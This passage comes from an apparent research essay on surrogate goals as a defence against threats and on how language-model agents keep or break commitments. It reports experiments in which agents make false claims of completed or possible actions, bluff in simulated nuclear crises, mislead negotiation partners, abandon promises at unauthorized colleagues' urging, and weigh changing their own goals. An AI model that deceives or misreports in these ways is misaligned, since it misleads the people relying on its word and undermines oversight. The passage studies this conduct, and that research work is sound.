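| 1 | 76% | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.23 |

The target does best here with a µ of about 1, although nearly a quarter of threats will still be aimed at its original goals. If p · T were 10, the bargaining loss would matter much less, and a µ of 3 would be better than any lower value in the table. If p · T were 0.2, every row would show a net loss.

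The threatener may also be unsure how strongly the target cares about the surrogate goal. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann 2019) shows that this can leave the target worse off. Suppose a threat against a goal with vulnerability x is worth 1 − 1/x to the threatener, which makes him risk-averse about vulnerability. He knows that the original goal has a vulnerability of 4, but he thinks the surrogate goal is equally likely to have a vulnerability of 3 or some higher number. He will choose to threaten the surrogate goal only if the higher number is above 6. If the lower number is 2 instead of 3, no higher number is enough.

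### A cheaper way to harm the original goal

An agent has good reasons to adopt a surrogate goal early. Baumann suggests doing so before making any commitment to resist threats, so that punishment for resisting also falls on the surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that an agent that already has the surrogate goal when it decides how much to demand will have something to lose, so it won't want to inflate its demands. But an agent that adopts the goal early has thought of fewer ways others might harm it.

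Baumann recognizes that circumstances can change how attractive each threat is. He does not examine growing awareness, and Macé and colleagues do not discuss surrogate goals, so one has to infer from their definitions how an open-minded agent would respond to a discovery.

Suppose the rival thinks of posting fake reviews, which cost him $20 and do as much damage as the advertisements. Threatening to post them is worth 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 20 = $112 to him, compared with $88 for threatening to burn $80, so he goes back to threatening the shop. The agent has kept its pledge about burnt money, but the pledge no longer protects the shopkeeper from this rival.

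If the agent is open-minded, it asks whether it should have adopted the surrogate goal, had it known about fake reviews. Let q be the weight it should have given to rivals who use them. With the surrogate goal, each threat costs the shopkeeper

(1 − q) × 180 + q × 380 = 180 + 200q

on average, and without it each threat costs him $380. The goal is worth having for any q below 1, so the discovery gives the agent no reason to drop it.

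But the agent would rather have promised to apply the ratio of 1.25 to any harmful act than to have named a sum. A threat to burn $16 would now work as well as a threat to post $20 worth of reviews. Such a promise covers methods that neither side has conceived of. It also covers methods that are more damaging rather than cheaper, because the agent gives in to the surrogate threat as often as it would have given in to the real one. However, the agent must be able to find out what the harmful act would cost. Otherwise, a rival could pretend to know of a $5 method and risk only $4.

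### When the surrogate threat becomes free or impossible

Baumann mentions that better mining technology might make platinum spheres easy to produce, or that other industries might use up all the platinum. Discoveries could affect burnt money in the same ways.

Suppose rivals discover that they can burn part of each banknote and exchange the rest at the central bank for a new one. Burning $80 now costs them only $2, so anyone who would gain more than about $1.33 from the shopkeeper's departure has a reason to threaten him. Suppose also that he sells in many towns and would normally face one threat a year, but the trick leads to five more, each from a rival in a different town. He now loses 6 × 180 = $1,080 a year with the surrogate goal, compared with $380 without it.

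An agent that considered only its present situation would drop the goal. An open-minded agent instead considers the weight q it should have given to the trick at the start. With the surrogate goal, it would have expected to lose 180 + 900q a year, which is more than 380 only if q is above 2/9. If q is below 2/9, the agent keeps the goal, even though it knows that rivals are now using the trick.

Those are the agent's options if it must either keep the pledge as it stands or abandon it. Judged by its reconstructed prior, a better policy would have been to count only the rival's real losses. The agent could switch to that policy now, and a rival who burns money honestly would have no reason to complain. But he might wonder whether the agent will later find a reason to disregard honest burning too.

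If the discovery makes the surrogate threat impossible, for instance because cash disappears, rivals return to advertisements. The old pledge is then harmless but useless. The open-minded agent would keep it and, if still free to change its goals, add another, such as an aversion to rivals deleting their own digital money.

### Goals that adjust to circumstances

To keep a surrogate goal neutral as conditions change, Baumann proposes a surrogate goal function, which assigns a surrogate goal to every possible environment. Nobody could write this function as a list, because it would omit environments that its author had not conceived of. A general rule such as the fixed cost ratio can do better, but even that rule depends on the threatener valuing money. An AI system with no use for money could burn any amount without a real sacrifice, so the rule would have to use something else that the system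 valued.

Baumann also considers an indirect surrogate goal. The woman could say she cares about whichever surrogate goal she would choose if she could work out all the details. This would cover every discovery, but an extortionist can't threaten a goal that nobody has identified, so he might threaten her life instead. Baumann concludes that the extortionist would need to be able to work out the ideal goal himself, now or later. Baumann also speculates that the ideal goal might make up for its vagueness by favouring the extortionist in other ways.

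She could reduce this problem by keeping the sphere as her surrogate goal until she and the extortionist can both identify a better one, so that they always have a definite target. But this would not help with the first threat after a discovery if the extortionist thought of a cheap new weapon before anyone had chosen a replacement for the sphere.

### Wanting to be rid of the surrogate goal

An agent with a surrogate goal may have a reason to remove it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, considered an AI system that regards a certain string of characters on a piece of paper as the worst thing that could happen. Extortionists would threaten to write the string rather than to harm people. But the system might realize that nobody would write the string if the system did not care about it, and it would then want to build a successor without that aversion. Yudkowsky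 concluded that the idea fails because the system's goals are not reflectively consistent, meaning that a system with these goals would want to change them.

The strength of this incentive depends on how the designer sets up the goal. The shopkeeper's agent considers burning $80 as bad as losing $500, so by its new standards each surrogate threat costs 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 500 = $380. If it publicly dropped the surrogate goal, the rival would threaten to advertise, which would also cost $380. The agent therefore gains nothing by dropping a neutral goal that only redirects threats. But once the banknote trick has attracted five extra threats, dropping the goal would reduce the agent's yearly loss from $2,280 to $380. Yudkowsky's system has an even stronger incentive, because it considers the string worse than anything else an extortionist could threaten.

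Yudkowsky suggested that this might be repaired by choosing an event that would happen at least once even if nobody made a threat. The system would then have a reason to keep the aversion, so that it could prevent the event. Preventing it would take a little effort, which conflicts with the aim of not interfering with the system's other goals. But the effort might help convince threateners that the goal is real.

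Baumann notes that the agent may also want to adopt another surrogate goal. It now considers burnt money worth protecting, and a second surrogate goal would reduce its loss per threat from $380 to $180. Its successor could reason the same way about the second goal. The shopkeeper does not mind which harmless thing his rivals threaten, but they might lose track of his current goal. If each replacement made them 10% less confident that they knew it, their doubt would reach 34% after four replacements. That is above the limit of one third, so they would go back to threatening the shop.

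### Forbidding further changes

Baumann replies to Yudkowsky that the agent could commit to not changing its goals again, for example by valuing its new goals for their own sake. He doesn't think reflective inconsistency is an insurmountable problem, though he isn't sure this solution is satisfactory.

He credits Johannes Treutlein with a worry about making such changes impossible, because there may be good reasons to change one's goals that nobody has discovered yet. The disappearance of cash would be one such reason. A complete ban makes the agent closed-minded about its goals, and if cash disappeared, the agent would have to keep an aversion that no longer deflected threats.

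A narrower ban could forbid only changes that make surrogate threats less effective than default threats. The agent could then add new surrogate goals and revise its original ones. But if it came to care twice as much about the shop, it would also have to care twice as much about burnt money. Otherwise, rivals would do better to threaten the shop.

An open-minded agent might not accept even this narrower ban, depending on which values it uses to judge its past choices. If it uses its new values, it has no reason to drop a neutral surrogate goal, but if it uses its original ones, it may notice that it could let the rival burn his money. Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values.

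### Responding to threats without a new goal

Baumann points out that an updateless agent does not have to change its goals. It can keep U and respond to surrogate threats as if it were maximizing U + V. When the rival threatens to burn $80, the agent knows refusing would cost the shopkeeper nothing. It still gives in 60% of the time, because rivals would otherwise threaten to advertise. Like the hitchhiker who pays once she is safe, it keeps to a policy that was best from the start. Baumann suggests this might be a cleaner way to think about the topic, because it avoids vague terms such as "utility function modification". He also thinks reflective inconsistency is probably not a problem for updateless agents.

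If the agent knew from the beginning that it could refuse surrogate threats for free, it learns nothing new when it notices the temptation to do so. If this had never occurred to it, an open-minded agent asks what share of rivals, s, it should have expected to foresee its refusal. If it plans to refuse, those rivals threaten to advertise and each costs the shopkeeper $380, while the others burn their money and cost him nothing, so the average cost per rival is $380 × s. If it honours surrogate threats, every rival costs him $180. It should therefore keep the pledge only if s is above 180/380, or about 47%.

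An agent would keep its pledge if others could read it easily. If they could not, it would stop honouring surrogate threats, and rivals who worked this out would return to the advertisements. A closed-minded updateless agent would not have this weakness, but it would keep giving in to rivals who used the banknote trick.

One could combine the two by having the agent leave its choice of surrogate goal open and promise only that a rival will never do worse by making a surrogate threat than he would have done with his best default threat. The agent could still exclude the banknote trick or replace cash with digital money, but it could not decide to ignore surrogate threats altogether. To rely on this promise, rivals would need to know how often the agent would have given in to real threats. If the surrogate goal works well, few people will make real threats, so rivals will have little recent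 behaviour to judge from.

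## Tests of surrogate goals and promises in language-model agents

Rivals may have few chances to see how an agent responds to real threats. If the agent runs on a large language model (LLM), experimenters can instead present each threat to it many times and count how often it gives in. Oesterheld and colleagues did this in what seem to be the first experiments on surrogate goals. Other researchers have tested whether LLM agents keep promises, but apparently nobody has tested what happens to a promise when the agent conceives of something new.

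### One situation, three threats

Oesterheld and colleagues generated 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected most of them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its online directory. In the default version, the company threatens to spend a certain sum on spreading rumours about the owner, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn the same sum. Each scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threatener would waste the money on something irrelevant, such as baking pineapple pizzas. An agent with the surrogate goal should respond the same way to the first two threats and ignore the third.

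In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the first two responses match trivially. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to default ones. The experimenters therefore gave every model detailed advice, with examples, about which threats justify a concession. They then presented each threat to each model 20 times and used the share of concessions to estimate the model's probability of giving in.

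### Four ways to install the goal

The simplest method was to instruct the model in its prompt to treat a threat to burn $1,000 exactly like a threat to spend $1,000 on harming the user.

The second method was fine-tuning, or training a model further on chosen examples. The experimenters collected responses to default threats and trained GPT-3.5 to give the same responses to the matching surrogate threats. They trained on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32. They fine-tuned the model in April 2024, and newer models had long superseded it by 2026. It did better when they trained it on its own responses than on those of the more capable GPT-4.

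The third method splits the task into three steps, and ordinary code passes the results from one to the next. First, the model checks whether somebody is threatening to burn their own money. If so, the second step rewrites the scenario so that the threatener would spend the same amount on doing real harm. Third, the model reads only the rewritten scenario and decides whether to give in. The fourth method is the same, except that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 does the rewriting.

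Each step has a separate context containing only the text for that step, so the model isn't told that the threat is a surrogate one when it decides whether to give in. With that information, it might resist more often, since burnt money does the user no harm, or the mention of surrogate goals might lead it to give a textbook game theory answer. If the first two steps work correctly, neither can happen, and the agent treats the surrogate threat just as it would have treated the default one.

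### How closely the responses matched

For each scenario, let p be the probability that the original model gives in to the default threat, and p′ the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. The error is the average of (p′ − p)² over all scenarios. An error of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points, because √0.001 is about 0.03.

With only 20 answers per threat, chance alone makes the two shares differ, so Oesterheld and colleagues subtract the amount that chance would be expected to add. Suppose the original model gives in 12 times out of 20 and the modified one 14 times. The squared difference is 0.1² = 0.01, and the correction is

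(0.6 × 0.4)/19 + (0.7 × 0.3)/19 ≈ 0.024,

which gives an estimate of about −0.014. A true squared difference cannot be negative, but these estimates are right on average, and averaging over many scenarios makes them more precise.

Fine-tuning produced the closest match, followed closely by the three-step method. The simple prompt did much worse on all the models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so its three-step result covers only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to default threats almost unchanged, whereas the simple prompt altered them.

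The experimenters also tested whether the agents would start protecting money when nobody was making a threat, using 1,216 scenarios in which banknotes might burn for some other reason, such as an accident or a work of art. The last column gives the approximate change in the probability that the agent would act to save the money.

| Method | Match between surrogate and default threats | Change when there is no threat |
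|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with no reasoning before the answer | Poor | More than 10 points |
| Prompt, with reasoning first | Poor | Slightly more than 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Closest | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The three-step method also handled pointless threats well, as fine-tuning generally did, but the prompt gave inconsistent results. On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the prompt greatly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, mostly because the model refused more questions, but did not affect GPT-4's. The other methods had little or no effect on scores. The three-step method has an advantage on these tests because the model answers as if it had no surrogate goal when the first step finds no surrogate threat.

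### What the matched responses leave open

These results show that designers can make an agent respond the same way to two kinds of threat described in advance. They don't show what the agent would do after its awareness grows. In the three-step method, the first step checks only for people burning their own banknotes, so it would probably miss a rival who threatened to delete digital money. The second step preserves the stated cost, so if a rival burned $80 and got $78 back from the central bank, the agent might still respond as it would to an $80 threat.

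The deciding step could not correct either mistake, because its context does not show that there was a surrogate threat. Separating the contexts keeps the agent from noticing that it could refuse without losing anything, but also from noticing a good reason to revise the goal. In effect, the agent is closed-minded about its surrogate goal until somebody rewrites its instructions.

The experiment also had no threatener who could choose between the threats. A rival who could run the agent might check its responses himself, but one who had only read an announcement would have to trust it. Even a rival who had run the agent might worry that the shopkeeper would later remove the first two steps, which would be easy.

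### Promises that somebody else tries to cancel

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what an agent does when something new comes up after it has made a promise. In the paper's simulated office, an employee called Alice asks a shared assistant to book a room once an agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do so. Someone then posts another message about the booking. Only Alice, or a person she or the employer has authorized, may release the assistant from its promise.

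Six models each completed 1,080 test episodes. The table shows how often they dropped promises they should have kept. The last two columns cover cases in which someone with no right to cancel the promise told the assistant, or hinted, that it need not act, and the assistant dropped the promise without asking Alice.

| Model | Nobody cancelled | Unauthorized message | Unauthorized message, with a written rule about who may cancel |
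|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 19% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 61% | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 64% | 21% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 28% | 1% |

GPT-6.1 Sol usually checked with Alice when a colleague only hinted that the room was unnecessary, but it dropped the promise in 83% of cases when a colleague directly told it not to book. A one-paragraph rule almost eliminated these mistakes. The first column somewhat overstates forgetfulness because one type of request left out the text the assistant was supposed to post, and some models asked for it instead of posting.

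In some episodes, a colleague claimed that the promise had become impossible to keep, for example because the room was closed that day. The assistant could check this with a tool. Without the written rule, GPT-6.1 Sol used the tool in 65% of cases and Qwen3.8-27B in 56%, while the other four models used it in at most 35%. Anyone can get an agent that accepts such claims unchecked to break a promise by supplying an excuse, as when the borrower's friend persuades her that she cannot repay the bank.

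Wei and colleagues also let five of the models keep a written record of their promises. Without the rule, the models recorded between 42% and 85% of the unauthorized messages as genuine cancellations. GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of cases correctly with both the record and the rule, and 49% with the rule alone.

However, the assistant would already have been aware that a room could be closed, and it gained nothing by dropping its promise. The experiment therefore measures forgetfulness and deference to colleagues, which both raise the probability r that a promise will fail even if the agent discovers nothing.

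### Promises that are costly to keep

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a reason to break their word. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then let it choose its action in private. In one game, three players have five tokens each and can contribute them to a pool, which grows by half before they share it equally. A player who has announced a contribution of five tokens can gain 2.5 by contributing nothing, which leaves each of the others with 2.5 fewer.

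Across six games, nine models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases on average, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They did so 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, but 38.4% of the time when their gain would harm it.

Like the hitchhiker in town, these models needed no new idea to be tempted to break their word. But the experimenters had chosen the models' announcements, told the models to maximize their own payoffs and imposed no penalty for a breach. Shi and colleagues expect that models would also break promises they had made themselves, but a model might take a promise more seriously if it had made the promise to get someone's help.

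*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) addresses part of this concern by having agents negotiate their own contracts, which run over time and do not cover every event. The agents still broke these contracts when it suited them. Instructions not to break them made breaches rarer, but often left the agents substantially worse off.

A contract that the parties can renegotiate may also expose one of them to hold-up. For example, once a supplier has bought materials that are useless to anyone else, her customer can demand a lower price. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that giving one agent an option to trade on agreed terms did not prevent hold-up when the agents could renegotiate.

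Some promises are worthless from the start because the agent has no means of keeping them. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". Four fairly small models without tools promised something they could not do, or claimed to have done it already, in 45.9% of their responses. GPT-6.1 Sol did this in 4.4%. Telling the smaller models that they could act only when the user wrote to them, and would remember nothing afterwards, cut their failures nearly in half. Anyone relying on an agent's promise should therefore find out what the agent can do before estimating how likely it is to change its mind.

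### Bluffs and private information

Threats have received less attention than promises, but in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model announced what it would do and privately chose an action. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72–75% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash only 50%. Opponents rated the first two models highly credible about half the time, and Gemini only 21% of the time.

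An opponent could still misjudge a model by relying on how often its actions matched its announcements on average. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but once a crisis turned nuclear, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. The models chose their announcement and action in the same step, so a mismatch was usually a bluff, not a later change of mind.

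Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, studied a different kind of dishonesty. Pairs of agents haggled over cheap goods such as rice, and in some trials only one agent knew both sides' price limits. A judge model rated the informed agent's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful). All five models tested averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the score for misleading but technically true statements. The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting. Training agents to make more profit improved their bargaining but made them less honest.

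An agent that misleads others about its price limit might also pretend to have made a discovery, a claim at least as hard for them to check as the price limit. If so, training agents for profit could be making their promises less credible.

### An experiment with a new idea

Testing whether a pledge survives awareness growth requires an idea that the agent lacked when it made the pledge. Such ideas are hard to find for language models, which have read about almost everything, but experimenters could invent a country with its own currency and banking rules. The shopkeeper's agent would first pledge to treat burnt money as it treats hostile advertisements. The experimenters would then save a copy of the agent and ask the copy how rivals might abuse the pledge. If the copy did not think of exchanging burnt notes for new ones, they would tell the original agent that the invented country's central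 bank allows this, and how many similar countries' central banks do too.

The agent would then decide whether to keep its pledge for another year. If the shopkeeper's losses are the same as before, an open-minded agent should drop the pledge only if the share of such countries is above 2/9. The answers would therefore distinguish three kinds of agent:

| What the agent learns | Open-minded | Closed-minded | Considers only its present situation |
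|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Keeps the pledge | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Its bank replaces burnt notes, as 5% of banks do | Keeps it | Keeps it | Drops it |
| Its bank replaces burnt notes, as 50% of banks do | Drops it | Keeps it | Drops it |

The first row would also show how often the agent forgets its pledge. The experimenters should record whether an agent that drops the pledge says so, because a rival can adapt before making his next threat only if the change is announced. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) uses the term "agreement abandonment" for breaking a public commitment without warning, retraction or renegotiation.

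Experimenters could test whether others believe the pledge by having a second model play the rival. They would tell it that the agent might learn something before responding, then have it choose between threatening to spend $100 on advertisements and threatening to burn a smaller sum, b. The more the rival doubts the pledge, the smaller b must be before it prefers the threat to burn money, so the experimenters could lower b until the rival switches and infer its doubt from the value at which it does. With the shopkeeper's earlier figures, switching at about $61 implies that the rival sees a 10% chance that the agent will ignore threats to burn money, and switching at about $31 implies a 20% chance.

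Experimenters could compare how often an agent drops its pledge with how often its rivals expect it to, judging by their behavior. If the agent drops the pledge 2% of the time but rivals behave as if the figure were 20%, the pledge is reliable but not very credible. Letting some rivals run a copy of the agent while others see only its announcement would show how much inspection can narrow that gap.
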